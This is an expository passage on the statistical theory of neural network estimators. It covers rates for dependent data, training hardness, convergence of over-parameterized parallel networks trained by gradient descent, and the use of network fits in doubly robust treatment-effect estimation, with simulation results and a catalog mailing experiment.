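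Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, give the example

X_{t+1} = (X_t + e_{t+1})/√2,

where X₁ and the shocks e_t are independent standard normal variables. Its correlation halves every two steps, and for large s its mixing coefficient is about 0.32 × 2^(−s/2).

Blocking reduces this problem to the independent case. We cut the series into blocks of length a. For each j = 1, ..., a, the jth observations of all the blocks form a subsequence of n/a observations spaced a steps apart. We can replace all the observations in a subsequence with independent draws from the same distribution, and the replacements equal the originals except with probability at most (n/a)β_a.

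The earlier bound on the fluctuation of every network then holds for each subsequence, with n/a in place of n. The fluctuation over the whole series is the average of the fluctuations over the subsequences, so it satisfies the same bound. The total failure probability is at most

a·e^(−γ) + nβ_a.

The effective sample size is therefore n divided by a. For the example series with a million observations, keeping nβ_a below 0.001 requires a = 57, which leaves about 17,500 effective observations. With exponential mixing, a grows only like log n, so the exponent of the rate does not change. Slower mixing lowers the exponent. If β_s falls like s^(−4), for example, a must be larger than n^(1/4), and an exponent of 1/2 becomes about 3/8.

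Blocking can understate the precision of estimates from dependent data. In the example series, the sample mean of X is as precise as the mean of about 172,000 independent observations, ten times the effective sample size that blocking gives.

Kohler and colleagues prove a rate for networks trained by gradient descent on exponentially β-mixing data. For a β-smooth target and any ε > 0, the average squared error is of order

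n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε),

the same as their group had obtained for independent data. The ε absorbs any loss of logarithmic factors. If the inputs lie on a d*-dimensional manifold, d* replaces d. The theorem allows sub-Gaussian outcomes, and it also holds for mixing coefficients of order exp(−cs^κ) with 0 < κ < 1. If the noise is independent over time and of the inputs, it is enough that the inputs mix.

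The theorem applies to the error at a new pair (X, Y) that is independent of the whole training series. Forecasting the next observation in the series requires a further argument, because that observation is not independent of the training data.

### An optimization gap adds to the bound

Suppose training stops at a network f̂ whose average loss is η above the minimum. The comparison with the closest network f_n then becomes

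E_n[g_f̂] ≤ E_n[g_{f_n}] + η,

where g_f is the excess loss of f over the target. The self-bounding step ends by doubling what remains on the right side, so the gap adds at most 2η to the excess risk. For squared loss, stopping 0.001 above the minimum adds at most 0.002 to the squared error. Jiao and colleagues have the same factor of two in their asymmetric decomposition and a factor of one in the symmetric version. Training therefore only needs to bring the gap down to the order of the other error terms.

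We cannot observe η because we do not know the minimum. But the proof uses the minimum only to compare f̂ with f_n, so the trained network's average loss only has to be not much higher than that of some network known to approximate the target well. Jiao and colleagues base their analysis of gradient descent on this weaker requirement.

### How hard it is to find the minimizer

In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three step-function units can fit a given set of labels. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich showed in 2023 that fitting one hidden layer of ReLU units is NP-hard even with two input variables. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time on every data set.

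Other results were more precise but assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In 2022 Froese, Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier used it to argue that known brute-force methods for training networks with one hidden layer, which take time exponential in the number of inputs, are essentially the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis are no longer supported, but the refutation alone does not provide a faster way to train networks.

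NP-hardness concerns the worst data sets, and data from a regression model may be easier to fit. Very wide networks are also easier to fit, and several groups proved around 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent can reach the global minimum of the average loss when the network has far more parameters than observations. But a network that reaches this minimum need not predict well. *Analysis of the expected L2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) recounts a 2021 result of Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak that over-parameterized networks with minimal average loss can fail to attain the minimax rate. A useful theorem about training must therefore also show that the weights do not grow too large.

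### Why parallel networks are easier to analyze

Most complete results of this kind use a special architecture in which K small networks, each with its own weights, sit side by side and the output is a weighted sum of their outputs. Training starts with random weights inside the small networks and output weights of zero.

The proofs rely on a random search. If K is large enough, some of the small networks will start close to those an approximation theorem requires, and training only has to give them the right output weights. Jiao and colleagues show that if a small network has J parameters drawn uniformly from [−b, b], all of them fall within t of given values with probability at least (t/2b)^J. For the 25-parameter network from the beginning, with b = 1 and t = 0.1, this lower bound is about 3 × 10^(−33), so the proof needs more than 10³² random networks.

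Finding the output weights is a convex problem when the inner weights are fixed. After T steps of size λ, the best average loss so far exceeds that of any fixed vector c of output weights by at most

‖c‖²/(2λT) + λG²/2,

where G bounds the length of the gradient. Jiao and colleagues set λ = 1/T, so the first term is ½‖c‖² no matter how long training lasts. A large K makes this term small. An output weight of 2 contributes 4 to ‖c‖². Spreading it over 400 nearly identical small networks gives each a weight of 0.005, and the contribution falls to 0.01.

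The inner weights also move during training, which changes the convex problem. The proofs rely on training that limits this movement, either by taking small steps or by projecting the weights back into a ball around their starting values. These limits also bound the complexity of the trained network despite its size, much as a norm constraint does.

### Rates for networks trained by gradient descent

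*Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2023) uses logistic units and adds a penalty on the squared output weights. For smoothness β between ½ and 1, the average squared error is of order n^(−1/(1+d)+ε), which is close to Stone's rate only at β = ½. If the target is a sum of functions that each depend on d* variables, a modified network attains the same rate with d* in place of d.

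Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, removes the penalty and obtains the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for every β ≥ ½, using ordinary gradient descent on the full sample. Kohler and Krzyżak (2024), in *Rate of convergence of over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimates*, reach the same rate with stochastic gradient descent, which uses one observation per step. They project the weights after every step, and their estimate averages the clipped networks from all steps.

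For ReLU units, Jiao and colleagues present a theorem from the same line of work. The small networks have a depth of order log n. After each gradient step, a projection keeps the inner weights within distance 1 of their starting point and limits the sum of the absolute output weights. The final estimate is the network with the smallest average loss along the way. Its average squared error is of order

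n^(−β/(2β+d)) log⁵ n,

with half of Stone's exponent, because the proof uses a global complexity bound instead of a local one.

The table shows what the theorems require for d = 4 and β = 2. The first row treats the target as having smoothness 1, the most its theorem allows. The exponents omit logarithmic factors and the arbitrarily small ε.

| Training | Exponent of the squared error | Small networks, K | Steps |
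|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient with penalty (Kohler and Krzyżak) | 1/5 | n^34 | more than n^51 |
| Full gradient (Kohler) | 1/2 | more than n^200,000 | order K³/log n |
| Stochastic gradient with projection (Kohler and Krzyżak) | 1/2 | more than n^276,000 | order n⁵K |
| Full gradient with projection, ReLU (Jiao and colleagues) | 1/4 | more than any power of n | K²n² |

The sizes in the second and third rows are polynomial in n, as the theorems state, but with only ten observations the number of small networks required in the second row has about 200,000 digits. The later theorem for dependent data reduces the number of steps from order K³ to order K^(3/2), again up to a logarithm, but still requires a very large K.

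Targets composed of simpler functions are harder still. Least squares attains the rate of the least favorable component, but for stochastic gradient descent, Kohler and Krzyżak prove a rate with only half that exponent. Their result also requires K to exceed exp(n log² n), which is about 10^921 for 100 observations. For sums of functions that each depend on a single linear combination of the inputs, polynomial size is enough, but the exponent they prove is again half the optimal one.

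### How far these procedures are from practice

A parallel network is a feedforward network with most connections missing. Jiao and colleagues note that the proofs do not cover ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way, and that removing the projection step from full gradient descent does not justify removing it from stochastic gradient descent. The initialization is also unusual. In the theorems of Kohler and of Kohler and Krzyżak for smooth targets, some starting weights have a range that grows like n^(1/(2β+d)), so the user must know β.

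The theorems also explain little about how networks learn useful internal features. Kohler points out that his rate still holds if the inner weights stay at their random values and training changes only the output weights. The small networks are then a fixed collection of random functions, and fitting their output weights is linear regression.

The proofs may require larger networks than training needs. Jiao and colleagues trained between 8 and 512 small tanh networks, each with 34 parameters, to solve a differential equation in one variable, using plain gradient descent without projection for 40,000 steps. The median relative error in the solution and its derivative fell from 4.3% to 0.11%, and the inner weights moved less as the number of networks grew. The problem had no noise and only one input, so the experiment does not test the regression rates.

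### A trained shallow network with a fast rate

*Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (Yang, 2025) proves a fast rate for a narrower problem. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the noise is sub-Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of fixed but unknown degree k. The network has one hidden layer with random input weights. Its activation function is designed for the problem and is a weighted sum of components, one for each polynomial degree up to a chosen maximum.

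Training has two stages. A single gradient step on both layers determines which degrees to keep, and with high probability it finds k. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the output weights with the activation function fixed. The squared error is of order

d^k/n

with high probability, and this order is optimal.

The localized calculation for linear classes explains the rate. Once the degree is known, the target is a linear combination of p fixed functions, and the squared critical radius of such a class is p/n. With d = 10 and k = 2, p is 65, so p/n is 0.0065 at n = 10,000. If the first stage chose degree 3 instead, p would be 275 and p/n would be 0.0275.

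Unlike the parallel-network proofs that leave the inner functions essentially random, this analysis includes a step that estimates the target's degree from the data. But that step estimates only the degree, and the activation function already contains the right polynomials. The result does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, other input distributions or general smooth targets.

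## Using the rate in causal and other second-step estimates

Economists often fit a regression only as a step towards estimating a single number, such as the average effect of a treatment, and they need a valid confidence interval for that number. Farrell and colleagues derived their rates for this purpose. Xiaohong Chen and Halbert White had shown in 1999 that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units can converge fast enough for this, but there was no such result for deep ReLU networks.

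### Two models and one score

Let T be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for everyone else. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and we observe only one of them. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. To estimate it without a randomized experiment, Farrell and colleagues assume that, among people with the same inputs X, the treated and untreated have the same average potential outcomes. They also assume that the probability of treatment is bounded away from 0 and 1. If an unmeasured variable affects both treatment and outcome, the estimate is generally biased, no matter how accurate the networks are.

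Estimating E[Y(1)] involves two regressions. The outcome model μ(x) is the average outcome of treated people with inputs x, and the propensity score p(x) is the probability that someone with inputs x receives the treatment. We could simply average the fitted values μ̂(X) over everyone, but the result would inherit the average error of μ̂. A better method is to average the score

μ̂(X) + T(Y − μ̂(X))/p̂(X),

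which uses the residuals of treated people to correct the outcome model. If we hold the fitted functions fixed and take expectations, the bias is

E[(μ̂ − μ)(p̂ − p)/p̂].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the product of the two root-mean-square errors, divided by the smallest value of p̂. If both errors are 0.1 and p̂ is at least 0.25, the bias is at most 0.04, while the simple average could be off by 0.1. The score is called doubly robust because the bias vanishes if either model is correct. It is also orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the two models have no first-order effect on its expectation. A similar score, with 1 − p in place of p, estimates E[Y(0)].

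### The n^(−1/4) requirement

Even if we knew μ and p exactly, averaging over n people would leave a standard error of order n^(−1/2). The usual 95% interval is valid only if the bias is small compared with that standard error, so the product of the two errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). This happens if each root-mean-square error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at n = 10,000.

The squared error must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The perceptron theorem of Farrell and colleagues has the rate n^(−β/(β+d)), which is fast enough if β > d. Stone's rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), needs only β > d/2. Kohler and Langer's approximation gives ordinary perceptrons Stone's exponent, so β > d/2 is now enough for them too. The fixed-width rate n^(−2/(d+2)) is fast enough only with a single input.

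For example, let d = 4 and β = 3 for both models, so β lies between d/2 and d. The table uses the product of the two models' errors as the bias, sets all constants to one, and omits logarithmic factors.

| n | Standard error | Bias, perceptron theorem | Coverage | Bias, Stone's rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 51% | 0.0040 | 93% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0027 | 23% | 0.00025 | 94% |
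| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.00037 | 4% | 0.000016 | 95% |

At the slower rate, more data makes the confidence interval less reliable in the worst case, because the standard error shrinks faster than the bias. The actual bias may be well below the Cauchy–Schwarz bound.

The logarithmic factor also matters. With d = 4 and β = 6, the perceptron theorem has exponent 3/5, which meets the requirement in the limit. But even with a constant of one, n^(−3/5) log⁸ n falls below n^(−1/2) only when n exceeds about 10^216, so we cannot use the theory to judge whether the intervals are accurate at realistic sample sizes.

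### Fitting and averaging on the same data

The bias formula treats the fitted functions as fixed, which is justified under sample splitting, where we fit the networks on one part of the sample and average the score over the other. Cross-fitting rotates the parts so that every observation contributes to the average. With five parts, each network trains on 80% of the data, which raises an error of order n^(−1/4) by about 6%.

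Farrell and colleagues instead use the same data for both steps, arguing that networks need a lot of data and that the weaker conditions may not be worth the loss. Compared with using the true functions, the average score then contains three errors:

- E_n[T(μ̂ − μ)(1/p − 1/p̂)], which involves the product of the two models' errors;
- E_n[T(Y − μ)(1/p̂ − 1/p)], which averages to zero given the inputs and treatments, because p̂ does not use the outcomes;
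- E_n[(μ̂ − μ)(1 − T/p)], which is the difficult one.

The factor 1 − T/p has mean zero at every input. If μ̂ came from separate data, the last error would be of order ‖μ̂ − μ‖/√n. But μ̂ depends on which people in the sample received the treatment, so it may correlate with this factor. Bounding the error by a supremum over the whole network class would give order n^(−1/2) at best, as large as the standard error.

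Farrell and colleagues therefore localize. With high probability, μ̂ lies within some radius r of μ. Because r is above the critical radius, the largest value of this error over all networks within that radius is of order r². At n = 10,000 and r = 0.1, r² is 0.01, compared with an error of order 0.001 when μ̂ is fitted on separate data. The argument works only if r² shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), so a very accurate treatment model cannot make up for a poor outcome model, although it can with sample splitting.

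The same-sample proof also limits the size of the network. If r² is at least V log n/n, where V is the pseudo-dimension, then V must be below √n/log n, which is about 11 at n = 10,000 and 72 at n = 1,000,000. Sample splitting has no such limit. The fitted networks must still be accurate, but the reason for their accuracy doesn't matter, so sample splitting can also work for networks with more parameters than observations.

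### When the second step estimates a function

The effect of a treatment may vary from person to person, in which case the quantity of interest is a function θ(x). Foster and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, give a general theory for such problems. They call the functions needed only along the way, such as the propensity score, nuisance parameters. Let m(x) be the average outcome at x, treated or not. One orthogonal loss for θ is

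(Y − m̂(X) − (T − p̂(X))θ(X))².

Their procedure fits m̂ and p̂ on half the sample and minimizes the average of this loss over the other half. Given the first half, the loss is a fixed function, so the standard analysis applies to the second step. The remaining question is how the excess risk under the estimated loss relates to the excess risk under the true one. Foster and Syrgkanis prove that, when the loss has enough curvature,

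squared error of θ̂ ≤ C₁ × (excess risk under the estimated loss) + C₂ × (nuisance error)⁴.

Van der Laan calls results of this kind regret transfer, where regret means excess risk. For empirical risk minimization, the first term has the order of the squared critical radius of the class of candidate functions θ. If the candidates are networks of pseudo-dimension V, this term is of order V log n/n. Nuisance errors of order n^(−1/4) then add only a term of order 1/n.

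For the loss above, the proof involves the mean fourth power of the nuisance error, but the network bounds control only its mean square. A propensity estimate that is off by 0.1 everywhere has a mean square error of 0.01 and a mean fourth-power error of 0.0001. An estimate that is off by 0.5 on 4% of the inputs and exact elsewhere has the same mean square error, but its mean fourth-power error is 0.0025. Since networks can produce narrow spikes, a root-mean-square error of order n^(−1/4) does not by itself make the nuisance term of order 1/n. The average treatment effect avoids this problem because its bias involves only the product of two root-mean-square errors.

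The loss gets its curvature from variation in the treatment. If nearly everyone with certain inputs is treated, T − p is close to zero for them and the loss contains little information about their θ. Choosing a treatment policy is harder still, because the loss is linear in the policy and has no curvature. Foster and Syrgkanis show that the nuisance error then enters the excess risk bound squared. But the policy's excess risk is typically of order n^(−1/2) anyway, so a nuisance error of order n^(−1/4) is again enough.

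Without orthogonality, nuisance errors can add much more excess risk. In weighted regression, for example, each observation receives an estimated weight that corrects for how the sample was selected. Van der Laan bounds the added excess risk by a multiple of the mean squared relative error in the weights. If the weights are off by 10%, the bound is of order 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for a fourth-power term.

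### Nuisance functions fitted on the same sample

Van der Laan also analyzes function estimates without sample splitting. Let δ_F be the critical radius of the target class and δ_G that of the nuisance class, and suppose that empirical risk minimization produces both estimates. For losses with curvature in which the target and nuisance enter through products, the squared distance from θ̂ to the best function under the estimated loss is of order

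δ_F² + (δ_G²)^(4b/(2b+1)).

The number b measures how well a small L2 norm guarantees small values everywhere. For β-smooth functions of d variables, b is β/d. If δ_G² is 0.01, the nuisance term is 0.0006 for b = 2, 0.002 for b = 1, and 0.01 for b = ½, which covers any bounded class. When δ_G is of order n^(−1/4) and the target class is smooth enough, the nuisance term is no larger than Stone's rate for the target, so estimating the nuisance functions does not slow convergence.

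The theorem helps little when the target class consists of unrestricted networks, because these can have narrow spikes, which limit b to ½. Neural networks are also unlikely to satisfy the condition on the nuisance class, and van der Laan recommends sample splitting for them. Sample splitting seems the better default unless the networks are very small, because √n/log n is a severe limit on V.

### How well the intervals worked in simulations

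Farrell and colleagues tested their same-sample method on simulated data with 10,000 observations, repeating each design 1,000 times. There were 20 or 100 independent uniform covariates. Treatment was assigned either by a coin flip or with a probability that depended on the covariates and ranged from about 0.30 to 0.75. The outcome was either linear in the covariates or quadratic with interactions, plus normal noise. They fitted nine ReLU perceptrons without regularization, ranging from three small layers to seven layers of 80 units. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average effect, from the worst network to the best.

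| Treatment | Outcome | 20 covariates | 100 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Linear | 94.5–95.5% | 92.9–95.8% |
| Coin flip | Quadratic | 92.9–95.4% | 90.2–95.6% |
| Depends on covariates | Linear | 94.5–96.4% | 92.4–95.5% |
| Depends on covariates | Quadratic | 92.6–95.3% | 90.5–94.1% |

The published table labels the last row "Linear" too, but that row's interval lengths match the quadratic design. With 1,000 repetitions, a coverage figure varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so the low values with 100 covariates are real shortfalls.

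Coverage was low because the intervals were too short, not because of bias, which never exceeded 0.004. In the coin-flip design with quadratic outcomes and 100 covariates, a network with four layers of 80 units gave intervals with an average length of 0.146 and coverage of 90.2%, while one with layers of 20, 15, 10 and 5 units gave an average length of 0.165 and coverage of 95.6%. A likely reason is overfitting. The larger network has about 27,600 parameters, and if it fits part of the noise, the residuals and the estimated standard error will be too small. Sample splitting would avoid this by computing the residuals on data not used to fit the network.

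The theory does not account for results this good. Even the smallest network with 20 covariates has about 820 parameters, and the counting bound on its pseudo-dimension is about 32,000. The theorem requires the sample size to exceed the pseudo-dimension, and we cannot verify that here. Farrell and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training, and other forms of regularization. Coverage usually stayed accurate, but bias and interval length increased.

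### The catalog experiment

The same paper applies the method to data from a large US retailer that mailed a catalog to a random two-thirds of 292,657 customers. The outcome was spending over three months, and there were about 150 covariates, including past purchases. Only 6.2% of customers bought anything. Average spending was $8.16 for customers who were mailed the catalog and $5.60 for the rest, a difference of $2.56.

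Estimates of the average effect from eight networks ranged from $2.37 to $2.61. The interval for the network with layers of 30 and 20 units was $2.22 to $2.87. The published means and standard deviations imply an interval of about $2.24 to $2.89 for the simple difference in means, so the networks added almost no precision. In a placebo test, Farrell and colleagues took only customers who had received no catalog and randomly labeled half of them as treated. The estimated effect was −$0.02.

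The networks were more useful for comparing mailing policies. Estimated profit per customer was $2.02 to $2.06 with no mailing, $2.19 to $2.23 with a catalog for everyone, and $2.33 to $2.37 with catalogs only for those who had bought something in the previous calendar year. In a search over spending thresholds, the best rule was to mail customers who had spent more than $400 that year, though the search and the evaluation used the same data.

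The experiment does not test the n^(−1/4) condition because the retailer randomized the mailing, so the treatment probability is known and the score is unbiased for any outcome model fitted on separate data. The same-sample theorem would still require β > d, or more than 150 bounded derivatives. For a composition of functions of two variables, meeting the n^(−1/4) condition with Stone's exponent for the worst component would require smoothness above 1.

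### Significance tests and policy learning

A common question about a fitted network is whether a particular input matters. Fallahgoul (2025), in *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests*, tests the null hypothesis that

E[(∂f*/∂xⱼ)²] = 0,

so that changing input j never changes the target. For a linear target, this quantity is the squared coefficient. Earlier tests of this kind assumed bounded weights and roughly d/2 + 2 continuous derivatives. Fallahgoul uses the localization argument of Farrell and colleagues to allow unbounded weights and assumes smoothness above d/2, the same threshold at which Stone's rate meets the n^(−1/4) condition. Outcomes must still be bounded.

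To be valid, such a test needs control of the derivatives as well as an L2 rate, because a fitted network can be accurate while its derivative is not. For example, if the network differs from the target by 0.01 sin(100x), its root-mean-square error is about 0.007, but the root-mean-square error of its derivative is about 0.7.

Lin and Syrgkanis work with derivatives directly. They study small changes to a continuous treatment, such as a price, when unmeasured factors affect both treatment and outcome. An instrument, meaning a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment, narrows down the possible response functions but may not identify a single one. They choose the response function with the smallest mean squared gradient among those consistent with the data, and move each unit's treatment in the direction of that gradient. With high probability, the first-order gain is at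 least

½E[‖∇ĥ‖²] − C(ρ² + ε²) − η,

where ĥ is the fitted response, ρ is the critical radius of the class of gradients (adjusted for the confidence level), ε is the approximation error for both values and gradients, and η is the optimization error. If the mean squared gradient is 0.2, the policy is certain to help, at that confidence level, as long as the remaining terms add up to less than 0.1. The theorem covers general bounded classes. For ReLU networks with bounded gradients, the pseudo-dimension bound of Yang, Yang and Xiang for network derivatives is a natural way to bound ρ.
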